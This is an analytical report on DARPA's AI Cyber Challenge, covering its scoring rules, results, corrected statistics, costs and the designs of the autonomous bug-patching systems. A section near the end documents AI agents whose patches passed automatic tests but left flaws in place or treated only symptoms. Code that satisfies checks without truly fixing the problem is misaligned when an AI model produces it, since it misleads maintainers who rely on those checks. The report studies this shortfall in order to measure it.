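# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC): what it showed about autonomous bug patching

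## What was the AI Cyber Challenge, and how was it scored?

The Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a prize competition for computer programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Two US government research agencies ran it from August 2023 to August 2025: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Seven teams reached the final. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the winner was Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. DARPA announced the result on 8 August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

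A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing length check that lets an overlong message overwrite neighbouring memory. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour. DARPA calls a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities without human help a cyber reasoning system. It wanted these systems for open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. DARPA's stated reason, in its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), is that open-source code makes up most of the software on American critical infrastructure, and that volunteers often write it.

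### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the final

DARPA had run a similar competition, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in August 2016 with seven machines attacking and defending programs against one another for eleven hours. Those programs were compiled binaries for a simplified operating system. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of AIxCC, points to two differences. AIxCC used the source code of real software, written in C and Java, and its competitors had large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Members of three finalist teams, including the winner, wrote the study with staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. They had the full competition database, but they also had a stake in how the event was perceived.

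In March 2024 seven small companies won $1 million each for written proposals. The semifinal followed at DEF CON that August. Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants, while DARPA (2024) reported receiving nearly 40 systems, so a few entrants probably never delivered one. DARPA ran every system on the same five projects: the Jenkins build server, the Linux kernel, the Nginx web server, the SQLite3 database and the Apache Tika document parser. The seven highest scorers received $2 million each and a place in the final. Three of these teams came from industry (Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse) and three from universities (Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain), while Team Atlanta included people from both. The prizes for first, second and third place in the final were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, which brought the planned total to $29.5 million. Finalists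 had to release their systems as open source to receive the prize money.

The final had three unscored exhibition rounds and one scored round. The exhibition rounds gave teams a chance to find and fix faults in their systems. They opened on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025, according to the schedule in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The scored round opened on 26 June and ran for about 143 hours.

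DARPA (2025) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, $50,000 to each team. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation provided experts. In the scored round, each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on commercial LLMs. Anything a system submitted after exceeding either budget earned no points.

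### What a challenge contained

Each challenge gave all seven systems the same package: the source code of a real project, tools for building and running it, a deadline, and usually one or more harnesses. Harnesses are used in fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. A large program rarely has one simple entry point for these inputs, so a harness is a small piece of code that feeds them to one part of the program, such as the text-extraction routine of a PDF library.

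For the final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input, sent through a harness, crash the program. To show it had found one, a system submitted a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which gave the exact input and the name of the harness so that the organisers could reproduce the crash. Many of these crashes come from sanitizers, which are tools that stop a program when it does something illegal, such as reading memory it does not own. A flaw earned no points if no harness could turn it into a crash, even if it was dangerous in practice.

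The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves and planted them only in the competition's copies of the code. DARPA calls these vulnerabilities synthetic. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wrote new bugs modelled on old ones because an LLM might already have been trained on descriptions of published bugs. A real vulnerability, or zero-day, was a flaw already in the software that neither the organisers nor the project's maintainers knew about. Systems earned points for real flaws on the same terms as for planted ones, provided that they could demonstrate the crash.

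The scored round used 48 challenges from 24 projects, with 63 known flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA describes all 63 as synthetic, but Zhang and colleagues write that a few were real bugs found while the organisers were building the challenges. The smallest project was libexif, a 16,000-line library for reading the data that cameras store in photographs. The largest was the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines and 12 of the flaws. The download tool curl had six flaws and the document library PDFBox had nine. Eight challenges contained no planted flaws and were used only to look for real ones.

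Sixteen of the challenges were full scans, in which a system had to search a whole code base. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the system also received a code change and could score only on flaws that the change introduced or exposed. A change could expose an old flaw by, for example, switching on a setting that let input reach faulty code it couldn't reach before. In delta scans with a planted flaw, the change was between 163 and 1,407 lines long, which gave the system a strong hint about where to look.

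During some challenges the organisers also sent out reports in SARIF, a standard format for warnings from static-analysis tools, which inspect code without running it and often raise false alarms. Systems had to judge whether each report described a real flaw, as eight of the 13 reports in the final did.

### What "autonomous" meant

The rules strictly prohibited human interaction while a round was running, as the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), noted. DARPA enforced this by revoking each team's access to its own cloud account when the round opened, so engineers could not restart a system if it broke down on the second day. During the round, a system could reach little beyond the organisers' server, approved LLMs and the resources it needed to build the software.

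Extensive human work preceded the final. *Two-year Recap*, by lkmidas, a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, describes about 15 people working full time on the team's system for the final. They collected more than 200 published bugs from over 80 projects as test material, though not all were usable, and supplied the system with inputs that had exposed past bugs. They also fixed by hand the faults that each exhibition round revealed. In AIxCC, "autonomous" therefore means that the systems ran unattended for six days, after specialists had spent up to two years preparing them for this format.

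The organisers also supplied the harnesses and a standard way to build each project. Five further challenges, including one made from the encryption library OpenSSL, came without harnesses, and DARPA left them unscored as optional research. Zhang and colleagues name writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems as parts of full autonomy that the competition did not cover. A project whose maintainers have never set up fuzzing would need this work done before a system of this kind could start.

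### How the points worked

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. Version 2 of the final guide, dated 6 June 2025, gives the score for one challenge as

**challenge score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)**

The four terms in brackets are sums of points: the vulnerability discovery score (VDS) for PoVs, the program repair score (PRS) for patches, the SARIF assessment score (SAS) for judgements on bug reports, and the bundle score (BDL) for bundles. A bundle is a submission that links a PoV, a patch or a SARIF report as belonging to the same vulnerability. The accuracy multiplier (AM) is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as a team's share of wrong submissions on that challenge grows.

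| Correct submission | Points |
|---|---|
| PoV | 2 × τ |
| Patch | 6 × τ |
| SARIF judgement | 1 × τ |
| Bundle with a PoV and a patch | 0.5 × (PoV points + patch points) + b |

The time factor τ falls linearly from 1 at the start of the challenge window to 0.5 at the deadline. For a SARIF judgement, the clock started when the organisers sent the report. The bonus b is 3 when a bundle also links the right SARIF report to the PoV and the patch, and 0 when it includes no such report. A bundle that linked a report to a PoV alone earned 1 point, and one that linked a report to a patch alone earned 2.

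According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers set these weights by how much developer time a submission would save. A patch scored higher than a PoV because it offered a fix rather than only proving that a bug existed. Even a correct patch submitted at the last minute, worth 3 points, outscored a PoV submitted in the first minute.

Patches also faced the strictest checks. The organisers applied each patch to the original code, rebuilt the program and ran functional tests to check that it still worked normally. After the deadline, they ran the patched program against every PoV for the same flaw, including those from all seven teams and the organisers. If any PoV still caused a crash, the patch failed. This made it harder to score by blocking one input without fixing the underlying flaw, but the check was weaker for flaws with fewer PoVs. In an example in the guide, one vulnerability has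 five known PoVs from three teams and the organisers, while another has a single PoV from one team, so a patch for the second would have to withstand only that input. DARPA separately banned patches that merely hide a problem, such as stopping a program from freeing the same memory twice by deleting every call that frees memory.

The accuracy multiplier follows the formula

**AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴**

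where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. Inaccurate submissions included PoVs that did not reproduce, patches that broke the build or fixed no known flaw, wrong SARIF judgements and wrong bundles. A second patch for a flaw that the team had already patched counted as inaccurate too. Two kinds of failure counted neither way: a duplicate PoV that did crash the program, and a patch that built but failed the functional tests. DARPA excused the failed tests because developers routinely revise a patch after seeing test results.

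If a system sends a correct proof of vulnerability (PoV) a quarter of the way through the window, the time factor is 0.875 and the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. A correct patch for the same flaw, sent halfway through, earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Correctly bundling the two adds half their sum, 3.125 points. If the system makes no errors, its score for the challenge is 9.375.

| Wrong patches beside the three correct submissions | r | AM | Challenge score |
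|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.375 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 9.34 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 8.79 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.684 | 6.41 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 3.22 |

A system kept almost 94 per cent of its points even if half its submissions were wrong. For a team with three correct submissions, one speculative patch would lose about 0.04 points if it was wrong and gain at least 3 if it fixed a further flaw, so it was worth submitting if its chance of success was above roughly 1.2 per cent. Only long runs of wrong submissions lowered a score much. Theori came third, although Carney, the competition's programme manager, put its share of correct submissions at 44 per cent in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides shown at DEF CON. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Theori would have come second without the penalty.

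Errors in bundles carried a heavier penalty. If any link in a bundle was wrong, its value turned negative. If the PoV and the patch in the example had each been correct but addressed different flaws, bundling them would have subtracted 3.125 points instead of adding 3.125, and the challenge score would have dropped to about 3.09. Matching a patch to the wrong bug therefore lost far more points than submitting several useless patches. The scheme gave the most points for proving a flaw, repairing it and correctly linking the proof to the repair. Submitting a few bad patches along the way lost few points, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a system was precise.

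### What changed after the semifinal

Much of the final's scoring was new. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), a PoV scored only if the system also named the code change that introduced the flaw and the sanitizer that would catch it. A patch could score only if the same team had already proved the flaw. Zhang and colleagues call this last rule a design flaw because it held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, a system could patch a flaw without having a PoV for it. The semifinal also applied one accuracy multiplier to a team's entire run, counted duplicate PoVs as errors, and used a diversity multiplier that could as much as double the score of a system that handled many types of flaw. For the final, DARPA dropped the diversity multiplier and introduced SARIF reports, bundles and the time factor.

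The working conditions also changed for the final. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* gives the semifinal limits as four hours and $100 of LLM use per challenge. Each semifinal system ran on a fixed cluster of three machines with no internet access, and teams could use only off-the-shelf models. In the final, teams managed their own cloud resources and could train custom models with approval. The final also dropped the Linux kernel, and every project followed the conventions of OSS-Fuzz, an existing public fuzzing service for open-source software. Teams therefore did not have to adapt to each project separately and could practice on other projects in the same format.

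DARPA clarified the rules on duplicate submissions late, in version 2 of the final guide, which it published a day after the last exhibition round opened and 20 days before the scored round. lkmidas recalls that 42-b3yond-6ug responded by building two new components to filter out duplicate patches, so close to the submission deadline that testing them was "a nightmare".

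## What did the final produce, and which figures are right?

Team Atlanta won the scored round with 392.76 points, 173 more than Trail of Bits in second place. In his award slides, Carney listed the points each team earned for each kind of submission. Subtracting a team's total from the sum of those points gives the number of points it lost to the accuracy multiplier.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Lost to accuracy multiplier | Total |
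|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | 0.42 | 392.76 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | 0.64 | 219.35 |
| Theori | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | 16.32 | 210.68 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | 13.51 | 153.70 |
| Shellphish | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | 0.12 | 135.89 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | 0.33 | 105.03 |
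| Lacrosse | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.14 | 9.59 |

Patches and bundles account for 141 of the 173 points between Team Atlanta, which won, and the second-placed team, while PoVs account for 27. Almost every bundle needed a working patch, so Team Atlanta owed its lead mainly to patching. DARPA also credited Team Atlanta with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but in Carney's figures Shellphish had the highest rate, with 94.83 per cent correct against Team Atlanta's 91.27.

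### Why the teams finished in this order

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, meaning whether a system kept working for all six days. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third and Theori's after the fourth. The most likely trigger is the Wireshark challenge in phase three, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori's logs also show LLM activity on phase-one challenges during phase three, which suggests that its system did not clean up finished work. Zhang and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses, because the teams chose which logs to upload.

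But late failures probably don't explain the whole margin. Only nine of the 63 known flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list came after phase three. A system earned 12 points for immediately proving, patching and bundling a flaw, so those nine offered about 108 points, plus a few for SARIF reports. Even if Team Atlanta earned all of those points, it must have been some 50 points ahead of Trail of Bits when phase three ended.

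Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on the machine that scheduled all its work and never recovered. From then on it produced only PoVs for a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for PoVs, but a bug in how its system submitted patches lost it most of its patch points. The winner's system also had problems and did no useful work on any of the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, which contained seven of the planted flaws.

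Team Atlanta also reports that its system skipped patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, on the assumption that such files were harnesses. Hours before the submission deadline, a test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, so the system would have patched nothing. The team fixed the line and later worked out that the names in the scored round would not have triggered the bug.

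Accuracy decided second place, because Theori lost 16.32 points to the multiplier and finished 8.67 behind Trail of Bits. All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain lost a slightly larger share of its points than Theori (8 per cent against 7), although more of its submissions were correct (54 per cent against 44). This can happen because the multiplier applies to each challenge separately, so the points lost to an error depend on which challenge it is on. Both teams made most of their wrong submissions in bursts on a few challenges.

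### How 70 planted flaws became 63

At DEF CON, DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported those percentages at the time. DARPA later added an editor's note to its announcement, saying that "upon further review" the competition administrator had put the number of planted flaws at 63. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the shares rose to 86 and 68 per cent.

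The note is undated. It probably predates Carney's interview on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, recorded some months after the final, because he cited "over 80%" found and "nearly 70%" patched, and only the new total gives a discovery rate above 80 per cent.

DARPA did not say which seven flaws it had removed, or why. In Carney's slides, the final has 53 challenges from 28 repositories, including five unscored challenges that came without harnesses. Zhang and colleagues' 63 flaws all belong to the 48 scored challenges, so the missing seven may have been in the unscored five, where a system could not have proved a flaw under the rules. If so, 63 is the fairer denominator. In any case, the rise from 77 to 86 per cent came from a recount, since the systems had found no more flaws.

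The corrected page still contains two errors. It refers to "the Final Competition's 63 challenges", although 63 is the number of planted flaws. It also states that teams patched 68 per cent "of the vulnerabilities identified", but that figure is the share of all the planted flaws. Teams patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, or 80 per cent.

The second error also distorts the comparison with the semifinal. DARPA (2024) reported that the semifinal systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, 11 in C and four in Java. There were 59 planted flaws in all, so the systems found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The corrected page describes patching as rising from 25 to 68 per cent "of the vulnerabilities identified". But as a share of the flaws found, the semifinal patching rate was already 68 per cent (15 of 22), and the final raised it to 80. Most of the rise in the headline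 patching rate therefore came from finding more flaws.

Even with the right denominators, the two rounds are hard to compare. The semifinal systems worked under tighter limits and stricter scoring rules, while the finalists had another year of development and newer models. The software and flaws also differed between rounds. Pooling the results favours the semifinal, because its total combines around 40 systems and the final's only seven. The gain from 37 to 86 per cent is large enough that some of it must be real progress, but there is no way to tell how much.

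### What a single system achieved

The totals of 54 flaws found and 43 patched combine the results of all seven systems. A flaw counts as found if any system proved it, and as patched if any system repaired it. No maintainer had a combined system to run in August 2025, so the results of single teams are a better guide to what one program could do.

| Team | Flaws proved | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
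| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 |

Team Atlanta's figures come from Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of submissions, and Trail of Bits published its own. Team Atlanta, the winner, proved at most 68 per cent of the 63 known flaws, and Trail of Bits, the runner-up, at most 44 per cent. Team Atlanta's patches amount to roughly half of that total, and Trail of Bits' to roughly 30 per cent. These shares are approximate because one patch could repair several flaws, and because team totals seem to include real flaws as well as planted ones. For example, the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain reports on its FuzzingBrain site that it found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them zero-days.

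How impressive these shares are also depends on how hard the flaws were. In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's lead developer called the six flaws planted in his project "rather straight forward". Three were in handlers for invented network protocols and were null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a memory address that was never set. In another, the code copied a web server's header into a 64-byte buffer without checking the header's length. He expected many current tools to find the six flaws, though he had seen only part of the code and had not looked closely at other projects.

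The results don't entirely support him. Two of those three null pointer errors were missed by every system. They may look crude in the source code, but they were hard to trigger. According to Zhang and colleagues, an input had to pass through cryptographic steps to reach them, including AES encryption in one case, and the LLMs kept getting the calculations wrong.

### The real vulnerabilities

DARPA's announcement also listed 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel, which Carney's slides place in the Linux service manager systemd. The systems produced patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java, and three of those patches came without a PoV. The systems successfully patched none of the real flaws in C, even though they did about equally well in C and Java on the planted ones.

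Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues report 25 distinct real vulnerabilities in ten projects, 10 in C and 15 in Java, with patches for 12. In *Hack to the Future*, Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which handled the disclosures, puts the number at 27. None of these sources explains the differences. Carney's slide marked the Java results as pending until disclosure was complete, and Woeste describes several rounds of testing, so the organisers were probably still sorting crashes into separate flaws after the announcement. The count of 18 is best treated as provisional.

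All 15 Java flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list were crashes: eight from exhausting the program's call stack, six from running out of memory and one from a missing class. Nine of the 15 were in one project, PDFBox. An attacker could use such a crash to take a service down, but would not normally gain control of the machine. The C list contains two clear cases of memory corruption, which can be more dangerous, in curl and Wireshark. It also contains four integer overflows, a memory leak and three crashes of less certain cause.

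OSTIF hired the security firm Ada Logics to reproduce each finding before anyone contacted a maintainer. Ada Logics reproduced all 27, but Woeste reports that some did not qualify as security problems. Under Apache POI's security policy, for instance, users should expect any type of exception when the software processes a document, so crashes of that kind didn't count. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other bugs, but the project had not fixed it.

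Some projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was because the teams had already sent the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs. Several disclosures included a patch written by one of the systems. She doesn't say how many patches maintainers accepted, and she lists no entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. She names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. Only 10 of Zhang and colleagues' 25 flaws are in these six. The other 15 are in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. In October 2025 curl's lead developer was still waiting for details of some teams' scans of his project.

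There is good evidence that the systems found real bugs that other people could reproduce, but much weaker evidence on how many of those bugs mattered to maintainers or how many of the machine-written patches went into the software. The history of the semifinal's one real bug is clearer. Team Atlanta's system found it in SQLite3, the team reported it, and the developers fixed it in their main code, according to Openwall (2024).

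Cybersecurity Dive reports a larger number: 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and Redis. These do not belong in the final's total because they came from a separate bug hunt held afterward. DARPA paid the finalists up to $200,000 each to use their systems on important software, and the hunt ended in March 2026.

### What a result cost

DARPA's announcement put the "average cost per competition task" at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Carney's slides define the figure differently, as the cost per successful PoV, patch, SARIF judgement or bundle. By that definition, a single repaired flaw could count as three successes: the PoV, the patch and the bundle linking them.

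The slides also give the seven teams' total spending on cloud computing and LLMs, about $359,000. DARPA did not publish the following figures, which come from dividing that total.

| $359,000 divided by | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 43 planted flaws patched by any team | $8,350 |
| 54 planted flaws found by any team | $6,650 |
| 336 attempts (seven teams, 48 scored challenges) | $1,070 |
| About 590 submissions that counted in the scoring | $610 |

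At $152 each, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes, four times the number of submissions in Zhang and colleagues' breakdown. The most plausible explanation is that DARPA counted duplicate PoVs, which earned no extra points. In that case, the 1,200 PoVs that last-placed Lacrosse submitted for one flaw would make up about half of all the successes, and Lacrosse would have lowered the average cost more than any other team.

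Carney said on the podcast that each vulnerability found or patch produced cost "tens to hundreds of dollars", which is also hard to reconcile with the totals. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, or about $3,300 for each correct patch, and Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or about $2,100. Trail of Bits prefers to compare cost per point, which was $151 for Theori, $181 for itself and $263 for Team Atlanta. By that measure Team Atlanta, which won, was less efficient than the teams in second and third place.

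These sums could overstate what a repair has to cost, because teams gained nothing by saving money and the spending also covered the search for real flaws and eight challenges with no planted flaws. But the sums leave out development, writing harnesses and checking the real findings by hand. Each finalist received $2 million to prepare for the final, $14 million in all, which is about 39 times what the systems spent while running. Bug bounties, moreover, pay for previously unknown flaws in real software. Dividing the whole $359,000 by the 25 real flaws gives about $14,400 each, which is well within the range of bounties DARPA quoted but far above $152.

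The speed figure is less clear. DARPA reported that teams submitted patches "in an average of 45 minutes", down from two hours in the semifinal, but did not say when it started timing. The scores allow a rough check. A patch's value fell steadily from 6 points to 3 over the challenge window, and Trail of Bits earned 101.21 points for 19 patches, or 5.33 each, so its patches must have arrived, on average, 22 per cent of the way through. Carney recalled windows of eight to twelve hours in the exhibition rounds. If the scored round used similar ones, Trail of Bits took between 1.75 and 2.75 hours per patch, and Team Atlanta, by the same calculation, took between about 75 minutes and two hours. The 45 minutes may therefore run from when a system had its PoV, or cover only the quickest patch for each flaw, and cannot safely be read as the time from receiving the code to delivering a patch.

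## How did the systems find and patch bugs, and were the patches correct?

Every finalist's system looked for crashes, wrote patches and tested them before submitting, but the teams differed in how they divided this work between language models and older tools.

### Finding a crash

The main older tool was the fuzzer, which starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds, changes them at random, and keeps any variant that makes the program run code no earlier input reached. Fuzzing works poorly when inputs must follow strict rules. For example, if a fuzzer flips bytes in a spreadsheet file, the program will immediately reject most of the results.

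Six of the seven teams used language models to write better seeds for fuzzing, according to Zhang and colleagues. A model worked out the required input format from the harness and usually wrote a Python script to produce inputs in that format. Some teams also used a model to write inputs that would get the fuzzer past points where it was stuck.

Five teams also had agents, which are language models that can call tools repeatedly and react to the results, try to cause crashes deliberately. An agent read the code around a suspicious place, such as a line that runs an operating-system command, and worked out how input could get there from the harness. It then wrote an input, ran it and revised it if nothing crashed. Three teams split the work between one agent that reached the suspicious line and another that triggered the flaw. All five teams passed the agents' inputs to their fuzzers, because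 an input that almost works makes a good seed.

### From crash to patch

Patching normally began with the crash report, which gives the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. A model then searched the code for the cause and wrote a fix, though four teams used a separate component for the search. The systems rebuilt the program and reran the PoV, and all except 42-b3yond-6ug's also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again.

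The systems also had to remove duplicates, because fuzzers can produce many crashing inputs for one flaw. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning system, Atlantis, used its own patches to do this. If an existing patch stopped a new PoV from crashing the program, Atlantis treated the PoV as a duplicate and wrote no new patch. Of the 122 PoVs that Team Atlanta submitted, 99 triggered 33 planted flaws.

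The loop worked well on a bug in the proxy program shadowsocks-libev. When the program's JSON parser read the word "true", it checked that three more characters were available but needed four, so it could read past the end of the buffer. Atlantis corrected the number and fixed the same mistake in the code for "false" and "null", for which it had no PoV.

### Three designs

Team Atlanta built Atlantis from many independent methods because it expected them to fail in different places. Several fuzzers ran alongside model-driven tools. Atlantis had eight patching agents, six of the team's own and two open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. They used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one the team trained itself. Atlantis tried its most reliable agents first and took the first patch that passed the checks.

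The evidence that this variety improved patching is mixed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the team's technical report, describes a trial on 22 flaws in which the best agent, MultiRetrieval, fixed 20. Two of the weaker agents fixed one of the remaining flaws, and Aider fixed the other. But in a later test on 92 competition flaws, with five runs per agent, the best single agents each fixed 84, and the team's five main agents together fixed only 87. The clearer benefit was reliability, because other agents carried on when MultiRetrieval hit a provider's usage limit during the final.

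Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, followed a fixed workflow of small steps and used language models only where conventional tools were inadequate. Four agents handled patching in turn: one found the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the patch and one analysed failures. The team avoided expensive reasoning models, believing that cheaper ones would be good enough for well-defined steps. Buttercup fed its models 12.8 billion tokens (word fragments), compared with 4.1 billion for Atlantis, but spent 28 per cent less on models.

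Theori's RoboDuck relied most on agents making their own decisions. It worked from a list of possible bugs produced by language models and the static-analysis tool Infer. Agents filtered the list, tried to write PoVs and wrote patches. RoboDuck earned more points than any other system for PoVs in Java. It could also patch a suspected bug without a PoV. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, written from interviews before the results came out, describes a policy of up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a PoV. Only 20 of the 63 RoboDuck patches that counted in the scoring were correct, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the system didn't filter out enough duplicates.

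### How far simple methods got

To find out how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran simple methods on all 63 known flaws. They searched for bugs with plain fuzzing, using 16 processor cores on each relevant harness for up to six hours. For patching, they used MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches code and writes patches, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both agents received a working PoV and a crash report for every flaw. MultiRetrieval used a model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed. They ran each method three times and counted a flaw as solved if any run solved it.

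These conditions were easier than those in the competition, where the systems had to find the right harness themselves and handle many challenges at once. The authors, who included competition organisers, had a stake in the results. Members of Team Atlanta led the study, the team paid for part of it with a gift, and both the fuzzer and MultiRetrieval came from the team's system, Atlantis. The study did pass peer review at the USENIX Security conference, where, according to Georgia Tech, it was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award.

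| Who found the flaw | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Competition systems but not plain fuzzing | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All known flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |

Plain fuzzing found three quarters of the C flaws but only 17 per cent of the Java flaws. Java inputs often have to follow stricter rules, and many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Six of the competition systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. The program reached some of these flaws only after a step such as decompression or URL decoding. A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce valid input for such a step, but a language model can read the code and write valid input.

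Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain added little except language models to ordinary fuzzing, and all three found flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Knowing which code had changed may also have helped, because 15 of the 22 extra flaws were in delta scans, where the systems had this information and the plain fuzzer did not. It seems to have helped mainly because a model could read the change and work out how to reach it. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also had fuzzers that steered towards chosen code without a model, but those two teams found no delta-scan flaws that all the others missed. Nobody has tested this directly by running a finished system with its models switched off.

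The systems still relied heavily on older techniques, since fuzzing alone could find more than half of the flaws. Team Atlanta concluded from its own system that AI was not enough without traditional program analysis. The organisers deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find. According to their notes, they meant the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

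The results for patching were similar. MultiRetrieval correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws, Claude Code fixed 33, and at least one of the two fixed 36. Most of those 36 needed a standard repair, such as adding a length check or deleting a planted backdoor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied the simple methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

The competition systems fixed 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, but failed on nine that at least one of the simple agents fixed. In one of these nine cases, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for a Wireshark patch, and building the program used up most of that time.

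### Patches that passed the checks but were wrong

The two patching experiments cost only $222 and $120 in model fees, but checking the patches by hand took a person-week for each agent. Of the patches that built, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests, 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 and 20 of Claude Code's 53 were semantically incorrect, because they left the underlying flaw in place or changed what the program should do. Subtracting these gives 31 and 33, which match the numbers of flaws fixed, so the figures appear to count one result per flaw. On automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval would have seemed to fix 90 per cent of the flaws, but it actually fixed 49 per cent.

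The count of 84 out of 92 flaws fixed by Atlantis agents in the later test was based only on automatic checks, so it may overstate how many were fixed correctly. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that checking only whether the original crash had stopped inflated success rates by an average factor of 1.83.

One of the wrong patches was for Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archive files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The planted flaw let a malicious archive use a disguised link to escape from the folder where the user was unpacking it. The correct fix is to check where each link leads and leave the link unchanged. The patch instead turned relative links ("the file next to this one") into absolute ones ("the file at this exact place on this disk"). This blocked the attack, but the links in a harmless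 archive would break if a user unpacked it and then moved the folder. The functional tests didn't cover this case.

Other patches treated the symptom rather than the cause. When a program hung in an endless loop, for example, the agents often only capped the number of repetitions. Some patches blocked one way of triggering a flaw but left others open, and one in systemd stopped a crash by removing a call that freed memory, which created a memory leak. Agents also struggled when the crash report gave little indication of where the fault was. *Prism* (2026), a paper on one of the Atlantis agents, reports that the agent fixed 77 of 92 flaws overall, but only 13 of the 21 where the place to fix did not appear in the crash report's list of function calls. The fixes it counts may also include semantically incorrect patches.

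Zhang and colleagues give a much lower rate of semantically incorrect patches, 16 to 21 per cent, for the more accurate competition systems. They got this range by subtracting each team's official patch accuracy (83.8 per cent for Team Atlanta and 79.2 per cent for Trail of Bits) from 100 per cent, not by reviewing the patches in the same way.

| Source of the patches | Patches counted | Wrong | Share wrong |
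|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval, expert review | 57 | 26 | 46% |
| Claude Code, expert review | 53 | 20 | 38% |
| Trail of Bits, official accuracy | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Team Atlanta, official accuracy | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Team Atlanta, its own review | 42 | 11 | 26% |

The official figures measure something slightly different, because a patch could count as wrong for reasons other than semantics, such as breaking the build, and the figures exclude patches that failed the functional tests. The competition systems also patched mainly flaws they had found, while the simple agents had to attempt all 63. The gap between the two groups therefore overstates how much better the competition systems were at patching.

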